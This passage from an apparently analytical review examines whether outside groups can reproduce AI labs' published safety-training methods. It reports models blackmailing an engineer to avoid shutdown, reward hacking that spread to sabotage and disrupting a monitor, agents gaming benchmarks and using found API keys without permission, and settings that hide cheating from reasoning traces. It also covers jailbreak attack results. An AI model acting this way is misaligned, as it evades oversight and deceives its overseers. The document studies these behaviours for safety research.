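*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* replaced OpenAI's unpublished rules with a new set covering twelve categories of harm, modeled on OpenAI's paper and public Model Spec. The researchers took requests from the public BeaverTails dataset and generated reasoning and answers with the relevant rules in the prompt. GPT-4o then filtered out the weak examples, leaving 500 for supervised fine-tuning.

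The researchers compared this with two alternatives on the same requests. One replaced the detailed rules in the prompt with a short instruction and a few example cases. The other trained the model to give a fixed refusal. They trained an ordinary Llama chat model and Deepthought, a reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters.

The table gives attack success rates in percent. In the PAIR attack, another model keeps rewording a request until it works, and PAP disguises the request with a misleading justification.

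| Training | Llama, no attack | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, no attack | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 44.4 | 19.4 | 6.2 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Detailed rules | 1.8 | 38.0 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Short instruction and cases | 0.3 | 30.5 | 12.2 | 0.3 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| Fixed refusal | 0.0 | 37.1 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |

Training on cases beat training on detailed rules in every column, though for Deepthought under PAIR the difference is only about four requests out of 313. It also did less damage to the models' helpfulness on harmless requests. Judged only by successful attacks, the fixed refusal looks best in most columns, but it produced the least useful assistant because it made the models refuse harmless requests indiscriminately.

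This comparison covers only SFT on 500 examples, whereas OpenAI started with a stronger reasoning model and added an RL stage, so the results don't show that OpenAI's method fails on open models. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that SFT gives reasoning models unstable safety gains that carry over poorly from one model to another, while RL improves safety more consistently. The missing RL stage could explain part of the weak result. But RL doesn't remove every difference between rebuilds, since Pathmanathan and Huang included GRPO and found that the choice of teacher still affected how safe the students were afterward.

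The researchers also tried putting the rules in the prompt without any training. This raised PAIR's success rate from 44.4 to 78.3 percent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model and from 33.6 to 58.5 percent on a 70-billion-parameter one, but lowered it from 84.0 to 55.8 percent on Deepthought, a small reasoning model. The result hints that training in reasoning matters more than size, though the test included only one reasoning model.

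Outsiders can also study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained with its own deliberative alignment procedure, including the RL stage, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025). A group could run the same tests on that model and on its own rebuild to see how far the rebuild falls short, though this wouldn't reveal the missing rules or settings.

### Reward hacking and wider misalignment

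Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this in the company's own coding environments also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Yudelson and Ivanov describe this wider misalignment as strong and consistent, and say it included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The researchers also found three remedies: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable so that training doesn't link the hack with wrongdoing.

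In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute published the most thorough rebuild of a safety experiment so far, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They wanted to study how reward hacking leads to wider misalignment but had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they first had to find out whether the effect appears in open models.

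They copied the overall experiment, the prompts, the kinds of hack the environments allowed, and the six tests of misalignment. They replaced Claude with Olmo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models of 20 and 120 billion. They used public competition problems instead of Anthropic's coding environments, and trained the models with a modified version of TRL running DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

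As in the original, models learned about the hacks in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the hacks and told the model not to use them. In the document version, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, then left the hacks out of the RL prompts.

All four models learned to hack in the prompted version under most settings. In the document version, both Olmo models learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models did not. When a configuration mistake combined the two versions, all four learned to hack. The researchers were therefore able to reproduce the hacking with open tools, although they first had to find harder problems and make their system faster.

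Wider misalignment was much less consistent. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for the document runs that learned to hack and for several of the most misaligned prompted runs. β is the strength of the KL penalty, which was 0 for all the document runs.

| Version and model | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Overall score |
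|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, Olmo 7B, run 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, run 2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, run 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, run 2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, β = 0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Prompted, Olmo 7B, β = 0.02 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2 | 18 | 4.3 |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B, β = 0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
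| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B, β = 0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |

Most of the misalignment came from two tests, one where the model could frame a colleague and one where it could disrupt a system that monitored it. The models rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions.

Training can change these scores even if the model never hacks, so the researchers repeated the RL with the hacks disabled as a control. In the document version, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was clearly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model was weaker despite its higher scores, because its control had also drifted toward misalignment. Across both versions combined, three of the models became significantly more misaligned, but GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned.

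### A different grader

The low scores are hard to compare with Anthropic's because Golechha and colleagues changed how they graded the answers. The original graders had worked well for Claude, but with smaller models they sometimes wrongly marked gibberish, confusion or an academic discussion of self-preservation as misaligned. One grader treated an empty or evasive answer about the model's goals as a bad sign, although many open models reply that they have no goals.

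The researchers replaced all the graders with Claude Opus 4.6 and a strict rule that counted only clear cases, such as deliberate harm, deception or seeking power. They also dropped two of the six tests. One was about goals, and the other required the model to decode a message before it could misbehave. Most of the open models could not decode it, so a small model would have looked safe just because it lacked that skill.

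These corrections were sensible, but a stricter grader would also lower the scores of a model that really was misaligned. Scoring Anthropic's original transcripts with the new grader would show how much of the gap comes from the grader rather than the models.

The overall scores also need adjusting, because each is the sum of the four test scores divided by six, as if the two dropped tests had each scored zero. Dividing by four instead raises the highest overall score in the table from 12.8 to about 19 percent. The differences between tests remain, but the wider misalignment looks larger than it does in the published averages.

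### The KL penalty and the remedy

The researchers also varied the KL penalty, using strengths of 0, 0.005 and 0.02 for all four models in the prompted version and trying 0.1 in a separate test on the larger Olmo model. In that test, models learned to hack faster with a weaker penalty.

With the penalty set at a β of 0.02, the Olmo models more often described an honest attempt at the problem in their reasoning, then hacked anyway. Without the penalty, their reasoning usually mentioned the hack, and the researchers saw more misalignment beyond the hacking itself. They suggest that a model that hacks without reasoning about it may only have memorized a trick. They call this tentative because they compared few runs. The table also gives little support for a link with misalignment in the smaller Olmo model, which scored 4.0 without the penalty and 4.3 with it.

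In these runs, the KL penalty seemed to affect whether people could tell from a model's reasoning that it was cheating. Someone copying a safety recipe could mistake the penalty for a minor stability setting. A rebuild with a different β might produce the same amount of hacking but make it much harder to detect.

To test inoculation prompting, Golechha and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model six times, each time with a different sentence, or none, added to its instructions. It learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when it was asked to. Inoculation had reduced wider misalignment in the original study, but in this one the highest rates on the monitor and colleague tests came from runs with inoculation prompts.

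This result is too unclear to count as a refutation, because the rates were low, the margins of error were wide, and the researchers used a β of 0.02, which they later suspected had reduced misalignment. An experiment that produces little wider misalignment can't show whether a remedy prevents it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces two open environments that cause reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and compares inoculation prompting with penalties for detected hacking. These environments give small groups a cheaper way to study remedies for the hacking itself.

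### Why was the effect weaker?

Golechha and colleagues couldn't train models with more than 120 billion parameters, and they suggest that larger ones might show more of the wider misalignment. Their own results don't show a consistent trend with size. The larger Olmo model scored higher than the smaller one in the prompted version but lower in the document version.

Yudelson and Ivanov tested a much larger model, Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. They ran Anthropic's six misalignment tests on their versions of Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B that had learned to hack. The scores were close to zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor test both before and after training. Size alone evidently doesn't produce the effect. However, they had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and it learned to hack less thoroughly than GPT-OSS did.

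Golechha and colleagues also point out that their environments allowed only a few hacks, which a model could memorize. More varied hacks might teach it a general habit of cheating that spreads to other behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied environments, but found even less misalignment beyond the hacks themselves. Their models seemed to learn a collection of tricks for programming tasks, and often gave up after one attempt in an unfamiliar environment.

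The starting model is a more promising explanation. Claude's training gives it a strong character, while many open models have trouble naming themselves. If a model has a consistent self-concept, learning to cheat may be more likely to change that self-concept to that of a bad model. Golechha and colleagues also suspect that open models associate reward hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does. Training on documents about AI safety could strengthen that association.

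Golechha and colleagues also ran an experiment that makes the RL system a less likely explanation for the weak effect. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with SFT on insecure code, which other researchers had found makes some models broadly misaligned. Its overall score rose by only about 4 points. Since the effect was small even without RL, the model or the tests may be responsible. In Yudelson and Ivanov's experiments, SFT on insecure code did make Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B misaligned, so those models can develop wider misalignment, but RL on hackable tasks didn't cause it.

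The training system remains a possible cause, since nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how its version worked. Both rebuilds also showed signs of instability. In several of the long runs at the UK institute, the reward fell almost to zero before the model learned to hack again, and the researchers don't know why. Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS model began producing random tokens in a small share of its answers late in its run. They discarded that part of the run but warn that the underlying problem might have affected earlier checkpoints too.

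Yudelson and Ivanov also skipped the synthetic documents, which may teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single, bad kind of behavior. Their absence can't be the whole explanation, because both earlier studies found some misalignment in their prompted versions, which had none of these documents.

A commenter on their post wrote that several private attempts to cause wider misalignment through reward hacking had failed and were never published. The commenter gave no details, but if the claim is true, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is.

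### Code that depends on the outsider's infrastructure

The UK institute had resources that many outsiders lack. Its researchers did most of the training on Isambard, a British supercomputer, and had help from the institute's engineers. A bug in their networking software slowed communication between machines, so they passed the small LoRA weights through a shared disk instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the code and ran most of the experiments.

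Golechha and colleagues released the environments, synthetic documents, evaluation code, prompts, settings and some of the trained models. They left out the training code because it was tied to the institute's internal infrastructure. Instead, they wrote a step-by-step guide to running all three training stages with standard TRL, and they expect this to reproduce the results easily.

The hacking result is probably right, since hacking appeared in many runs. The wider misalignment varied between two runs that differed only in their random seed, which scored 65 and 39 percent on the colleague test. Someone who follows the guide and gets 20 percent won't know whether the cause is chance or the missing code.

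Yudelson and Ivanov released their trained models, but they share the code for their environments only on request. They think it would be irresponsible to publish tasks designed to encourage misbehavior, because an AI company might train on them by accident.

### Open Character Training

Rebuilding a method is harder when the developer has published only an outline. Anthropic and OpenAI train their assistants to have character traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but neither has disclosed the full procedure. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) designed the first open version of this training, based on constitutional AI.

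The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a malicious one. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open model, answered a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts normally, and DPO trained it to prefer the larger model's answers. The model in training then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers used both for a round of SFT.

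These DPO pairs combine another model's better answer with the student's own worse one. *More is Less* found this to be one of the worst choices for safety training, apparently because models learned only the other model's style. The same method can still suit character training, where the style is much of what the model is supposed to learn.

The method worked on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. In one test, the original model gave an ordinary answer, and the trained model had to continue the conversation. The researchers measured whether a classifier could recognize the trained character, on a scale from 0 to 1:

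| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and the model's own reflections | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage also made answers more coherent. This weakens Zhang's claim that small models can't improve by learning from their own text, since these models were no larger than Zhang's. Maiya and colleagues found that collapse was a risk, but the models' conversations with themselves made it less severe because they were more varied than the reflections. The quality and variety of the data seem to matter at least as much as model size.

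For the loving character and one devoted to human flourishing, benchmark scores mostly stayed close to the originals. The largest changes were in Qwen. Its score rose by more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and fell by about 7 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The malicious character did much worse on tests of knowledge, but its instructions were to give misleading advice.

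The study tests whether a character lasts, not whether the model refuses harmful requests or behaves well as an agent. It also can't show how close the method comes to Anthropic's, because nobody has compared the two on the same model.

### Teaching Claude Why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic corrected a fault in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes misbehaved in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer who planned to shut them down. The researchers tried several kinds of SFT data and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such scenarios.

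| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also discuss ethics | about 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | about 3 million | 19 |

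In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, although it looks much less like the tests. It hardly helped without one step, in which Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

In separate experiments, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The improvement lasted through a later RL stage that rewarded harmless behavior.

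This recipe should be easier to copy than most because the largest gains came from text rather than RL. Anthropic published its constitution, the steps for generating the data and several of the prompts. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that the methods were developed using Anthropic's own infrastructure and tests, and that undocumented details may matter elsewhere.

### Two rebuilds of the method

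In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) adapted the method to models from four families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5 wrote, revised and scored about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Anthropic's constitution. To separate the effect of the values from that of training on well-written text, the researchers made a second set of the same size from a handbook about careful work, which contained no ethical content.

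They trained a separate LoRA on each set. A LoRA stores a change to a weight matrix $W$ as the product of two much smaller matrices, so one change can be subtracted from another:

$$W_{\mathrm{new}}=W+\alpha\,(B_CA_C-B_KA_K)$$

Here $C$ stands for the constitution, $K$ stands for the handbook, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the change affects the model. At the study's rank of 4, each LoRA stores only 32,000 numbers for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million.

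In the main experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on the constitution improved resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points. Subtracting the handbook LoRA increased the gain to about 30 points. With either version, the model almost never leaked embarrassing information in scenarios like Anthropic's. The handbook LoRA alone made the model easier to jailbreak, which is good evidence that the ethical content caused the improvement.

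The combined LoRA also made models refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests and do worse at programming and using tools. The benefits were somewhat smaller and less consistent in the other three model families. Still, this result shows that a group can get much of the benefit without Anthropic's training system, if it can pay for a strong Claude model to write the data.

The second rebuild was less successful. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) combined parts of *Teaching Claude Why* with Model Spec Midtraining, a related 2026 method that uses synthetic documents to teach a model about its rules before other training. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the original work on that method found that explaining the values behind the rules made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to excuse breaking it.

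Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one justified the other rules by their benefit to America. Training included documents, SFT and 60 steps of GRPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader.

The models learned the rules and cited the right reasons for them. But in scenarios like the ones Anthropic had used, two of the three models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original GPT-OSS, and the third did so about as often. Learning the reasons also made little difference when the researchers later rewarded the models for breaking the rules.

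In that later training, the researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as math problems. After 60 steps, the original GPT-OSS gave harmful answers to 82 percent of new disguised requests, and the trained models did so for 60 percent. After 120 steps, the two rates were about equal. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, the trained models argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for GPT-OSS.

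This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that the effects of its training persisted through RL, because Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behavior and this RL rewarded harmful behavior. It also doesn't show that reasons never help, because national interest is an unusual reason for avoiding harm and the researchers trained only one model on each constitution.

The failure to improve behavior in the agent scenarios is more surprising, because Lowet and Kurzeja's models did well in similar ones. The source of the training answers may explain the difference. Lowet and Kurzeja used answers written by Claude Opus 5, while Khursheed and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer the questions itself and then filtered out the answers that broke the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues also don't mention the rewriting step that made the largest difference at Anthropic. Training separate copies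 of the same GPT-OSS model on each kind of answer could test whether the source matters.

Other results from 2026 are also mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that later capability training removes some of the effects of such documents, and a study in which a small share of conflicting fine-tuning data erased those effects. In a third study they cite, documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable didn't prevent wider misalignment once a model had learned to reward hack.

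The more successful rebuilds also came from people with ties to Anthropic. Lowet was in the company's fellows program, and Evan Hubinger, who works there, is a coauthor of *Open Character Training*. These researchers may have known practical details that a complete outsider would have to discover. But Khursheed and colleagues also had an Anthropic researcher on their team, so such ties don't guarantee success.

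### The rebuilds compared

| Rebuild | Copied | Substituted | Result | Do infrastructure or scale explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI, Zhang | Principles, prompts, both stages | Llama 3 8B; GPT-4o as judge; DPO | Fewer successful attacks, worse chat, repeated text | Not shown; the known fault was in the data, and there was no larger run |
| Deliberative alignment, *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* | Reasoning from rules, filtering, SFT | New rules; 8-billion-parameter models; 500 examples | Detailed rules helped less than cases | Unclear; the comparison had no RL stage |
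| Reward hacking, Golechha and colleagues | Prompts, types of hack, two versions of the experiment | Olmo and GPT-OSS; new environments, grader and training system | Hacking in most settings, inconsistent wider misalignment | Possible; no steady trend with size, and Anthropic's system is private |
| Reward hacking, Yudelson and Ivanov | The general question and the misalignment tests | Kimi and GPT-OSS; varied environments; no documents | Hacking, almost no wider misalignment | Not size alone; training problems remain possible |
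| Character training, Maiya and colleagues | The general idea | A new procedure; models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | Lasting changes in character | No comparison with the original |
| *Teaching Claude Why*, Lowet and Kurzeja | Constitution, advice and stories | Small open models; LoRA or steering | Safer behavior, more needless refusals | Neither prevented a gain; a strong Claude model wrote the data |
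| *Teaching Claude Why* and Model Spec Midtraining, Khursheed and colleagues | Documents, SFT and RL | GPT-OSS-20B; new constitutions; answers by the trained model | Rules learned, no better behavior in agent scenarios | Unclear; the missing rewriting step is another possible cause |

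## Is a disclosed recipe usable knowledge or only a description?

Outsiders who tried to reproduce published safety results often had a detailed paper to follow, but when their results differed from the developer's, they couldn't tell why. Sociologists of science described a similar problem long before language models. They call what is missing tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that a skilled person uses but hasn't written down, and perhaps couldn't.

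### The laser that nobody built from a paper

The classic study is the sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which examines how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory had one working in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, and later those at five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on.

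Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, phoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Four of the 12 transfers he traced involved a person moving for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

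Secrecy explains part of this. Scientists who felt they were competing answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing else. One member of the Canadian laboratory said an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for someone else to do it.

But even willing teachers left things out, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, which its builders thought was insignificant. A British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and could not make them. A second British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratory with the equations could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking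 to the other two. But another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, and the copy failed.

Collins concluded more broadly that all knowledge depends partly on rules that may be impossible to write down. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he compared doing science to learning a language or a culture.

### What changes when the recipe is software

Unlike a filed electrode, code, data and weights can be copied exactly, so a developer who released everything could pass on much of a recipe without meeting anyone. The laser study therefore doesn't imply that outsiders can never learn a training method from what a developer publishes. Collins did not rule out building the laser from publications. He described a later article that included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although one laboratory phoned the authors to check the tolerances before following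 it.

Exact copying only helps with the parts that the developer releases and the outsider leaves unchanged. Most rebuilds use a different model, and then a published learning rate has the same limitation as the electrode equations, because the outsider doesn't know how far the value can move before the method stops working. Code can also depend on its surroundings, as the UK AI Security Institute's training code did.

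Software makes it much easier to discover which details matter. Anthropic, for instance, learned how much its rewriting step contributed by training a model without it. The laser builders couldn't remove one component at a time so easily. Much of what looks like tacit knowledge in AI could probably be written down if someone ran a few more experiments and published the results.

### Patent law's test

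Patent law has had to define usable knowledge precisely, because an inventor gets a temporary monopoly in exchange for teaching the public how the invention works. According to *The Enablement Requirement* (USPTO, 2013), a description is enabling if a person skilled in the field could make and use the invention from it without "undue experimentation". Some experimentation is acceptable, and the description should preferably leave out what people in the field already know. The US patent office has since updated this text, which is a chapter of its manual for examiners.

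The courts have not set a numerical limit on experimentation. In one case, a skilled programmer wrote the necessary program within four hours, which the court apparently found reasonable. In another, a court held that studies taking 6 to 12 months and costing about $50,000 did not by themselves make the experimentation undue.

The closest parallel to a safety recipe is *White Consolidated Industries Inc v. Vega Servo-Control Inc* (1983), decided by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that handles patents. White owned a patent on a computer system for controlling machine tools. The system needed a program to translate instructions into machine code, and the patent gave only the name of one, SPLIT, which was a trade secret. White argued that skilled readers could have used other translators or bought SPLIT.

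The court rejected both arguments. White had not shown that a skilled reader would have known which other translators were suitable, and an expert testified that writing a new one would take one and a half to two years of work. Selling SPLIT did not count as disclosing it, because if it did, the owner could control access to the invention even after the patent expired.

OpenAI's unpublished policies have a similar role in deliberative alignment. Outsiders can write their own rules, but they can't check whether these are equivalent to OpenAI's. The comparison with patents is only an analogy, since publishing a paper doesn't give a company a monopoly and no patent rule requires the company to teach readers anything.

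Courts weigh eight factors, known as the Wands factors after a 1988 case. The table applies them to constitutional AI as Anthropic published it in December 2022.

| Factor | Constitutional AI | Effect on enablement |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the claim | A way to train harmless assistants, shown on one company's models | Against, if the claim covers all language models |
| Nature of the invention | Several stages of training, each of which depends on earlier models | Against |
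| Existing knowledge | Published methods for RLHF, including Anthropic's own | For |
| Skill in the field | High among groups that had already run RLHF | For |
| Predictability | Low, since small changes to settings or graders can change behavior | Against |
| Guidance | All the principles and example prompts; RL settings only by reference to an earlier paper | For the supervised stage, less so for RL |
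| Working examples | One complete recipe with results, on models outsiders can't download | For |
| Experimentation needed | Modest for the supervised stage, unknown for the full RL stage | Mixed |

Examiners have to weigh all the factors together, and they would probably pass the supervised stage because it needs little more than a language model, the published prompts and ordinary fine-tuning. Whether the RL stage would pass is less clear, because the manual requires an inventor to describe any apparatus a method needs if people can't readily get it, and most of today's open RL frameworks didn't exist in 2022.

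A recipe can become more usable without its developer publishing anything else, because an outsider can use whatever is available now. For example, DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model for STAR-1, came out a month after OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment. A court would consider only what was available when the inventor applied for the patent.

Patent law also limits how broadly an inventor can claim. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the patent identified 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that did the same job, potentially millions. The Supreme Court held that the patent didn't enable so broad a claim, because an inventor who claims more must enable more. In an older case, an inventor had taught people how to produce a protein in one major group of plants but not in another. Similarly, Constitutional AI's critique step worked much better on some families of small models than on others,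 so a paper can give usable knowledge about one family of models and very little about another.

The other concerns microorganisms. Readers can't find a particular strain in nature from a description, so inventors can instead place a sample in a public collection, according to the USPTO manual. Similarly, nobody could use a description to recreate the weights of the helpful-only model that Anthropic started from, but a downloadable copy would solve the problem.

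### Four grades of usable knowledge

Enablement is a yes-or-no test, and it doesn't require the reader to match the inventor's results. Someone deciding whether to rely on a safety recipe needs to know more than that. Four increasingly demanding questions would give a better picture:

- Can an outsider run every step with materials they can get?
- Does the result go in the same direction, without a side effect such as over-refusal that cancels out the benefit?
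- Is the effect about as large as the developer's, on the same test with the same grader?
- Can the outsider predict which models, data or settings will make the recipe fail?

The third question needs much more precise measurement than the second. Suppose a developer's recipe cuts harmful answers from 40 to 10 percent, and an outsider's version cuts them from 40 to 22 percent. If the outsider measures each rate on a separate set of 100 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 5 to 31 points. The recipe clearly helped, but the outsider can't tell whether it had a sixth of the original effect or all of it. With 1,000 requests per set, the interval narrows to about 14 to 22 points, entirely below the developer's 30.

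Constitutional AI and the open character training of Maiya and colleagues make a useful comparison because the second recipe builds on the first.

| Question | Constitutional AI | Open character training |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders run it? | Yes, with substitutes for the starting model and usually for the RL system | Yes; code, data, trained models and the teacher model are public |
| Same direction? | Partly; Zhang's version resisted attacks better but was worse at chat | Yes, on three model families, in the designers' own tests |
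| Similar size? | Unknown; Anthropic used ratings by crowdworkers and Zhang used automated tests | Similar across the three families, but not yet shown by outsiders |
| Can they predict failure? | A little; Anthropic warned about too much RL but not about repeated emojis | A little; repetitive training text makes collapse more likely |

The evidence on whether character training has effects of similar size across models comes from a test of which traits they prefer. Maiya and colleagues asked each model to adopt one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, without saying which it had picked. A second model then judged which trait the answer showed. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterward, so the same recipe had moved three quite different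 models toward similar characters.

The release also shows why public code is valuable even when a paper is detailed. The paper prints the learning rate as $5^{-5}$, which equals 0.00032, but the researchers almost certainly meant $5\times10^{-5}$, or 0.00005. The printed value is more than six times as large, and Mahadik and colleagues found that settings within a factor of eight could determine whether DPO helped a model or harmed it. With the code, readers can check the intended value instead of guessing.

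Still, the high grades apply to the researchers' own method. They don't show how Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model's character.

### Can AI agents fill the gaps?

Whether experimentation is undue depends on who has to do it. A vague paper becomes more useful if AI agents can easily try the settings it leaves out.

*PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce machine learning research. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new research agent benchmark Paperbench*, each agent gets one of 20 papers, a computer with a GPU, and internet access. It has to write all the code and a script that regenerates the main results. The testers run the script on a clean machine and grade the agent's work against a detailed rubric. The best agent in the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent.

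Along with the paper, the agents get a list of clarifications that the testers wrote with help from the paper's authors. According to the acknowledgments in *PaperBench*, those authors explained their methods and shared additional materials. Even the people writing the grading rubrics needed to talk to someone who had done the work, much as the laser laboratories did.

Some later scores measure less than a full reproduction. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the benchmark in which a language model grades the code but nobody runs it. An agent could score well on it with code whose training would become unstable after 300 steps.

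Agents have improved a lot since then. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters* reports that in testing, the model reproduced a research paper's results on its own and then improved on them.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) provides more detailed evidence on post-training. It gives an agent a base model, a target benchmark and 10 hours on one H100, which would cost about $20 at the price Ai2 uses. The base models have 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the agents get no starter code or human help, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*. In March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions that the models' own developers post-trained.

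By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0 percent. Since the untrained models average 7.5 percent, the best agents went from closing about 36 percent of the gap to the developers' versions to closing about 72 percent in eight months. The results vary widely between tasks:

| Test | Base models | TrainExplorer | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (BFCL) | 1.5 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
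| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Open-ended chat (Arena-Hard) | 1.3 | 34.7 | 70.2 |

The agents caught up fastest on tool use, where a program can check the answer, and were furthest behind on open-ended chat, where quality is harder to define. Safety training is more like chat in this respect. The developers' models also have to be good at everything at once, while an agent trains a separate model for each test.

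TrainExplorer can serve as a test of how much written methods help. Its designers noticed that agents tend to pick a familiar method, usually SFT, and then make only small adjustments to it, so they built a library of more than 300 papers. A planning agent uses the library to list promising methods before training starts. Other agents then change one component of the pipeline at a time and compare each result with the previous version. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full system scored 37.8 percent. It scored 32.5 percent without the planning stage and 34.2 percent without the rule about changing one component at a time. Both the library's descriptions and the careful experiments seem to have helped.

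*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes this further by producing large numbers of post-training tasks for agents to practice on. Records of the agents' attempts can then be used to train a model to do post-training itself. The laser builders could pass on their skill only by working with someone, but if a model acquires similar skill through practice, anyone with its weights can copy that skill exactly.

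None of the seven tests in PostTrainBench measures refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers worked on safety, but they invented new fixes instead of reproducing published ones. An agent also can't obtain a developer's private model by trying more settings.

Agents may also get a good score without following the recipe. *PostTrainBench* reports that some agents trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used API keys they found to generate data without permission. In safety work, an agent could train a model to refuse almost everything, or submit a downloaded model that was already safe. Anyone who uses agents to reproduce a safety recipe has to check what the agents did as well as the final score.

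### Is a method paper enough?

White argued in court, in effect, that competent readers can fill the gaps in technical papers. There is a good case for this view. Experts don't need a paper to explain fine-tuning, and too much routine detail can hide the new idea. Lowet and Kurzeja used a published constitution and an outline of Anthropic's method to get safer behavior from small open models. Agents strengthen the case because they make it easier to try alternatives.

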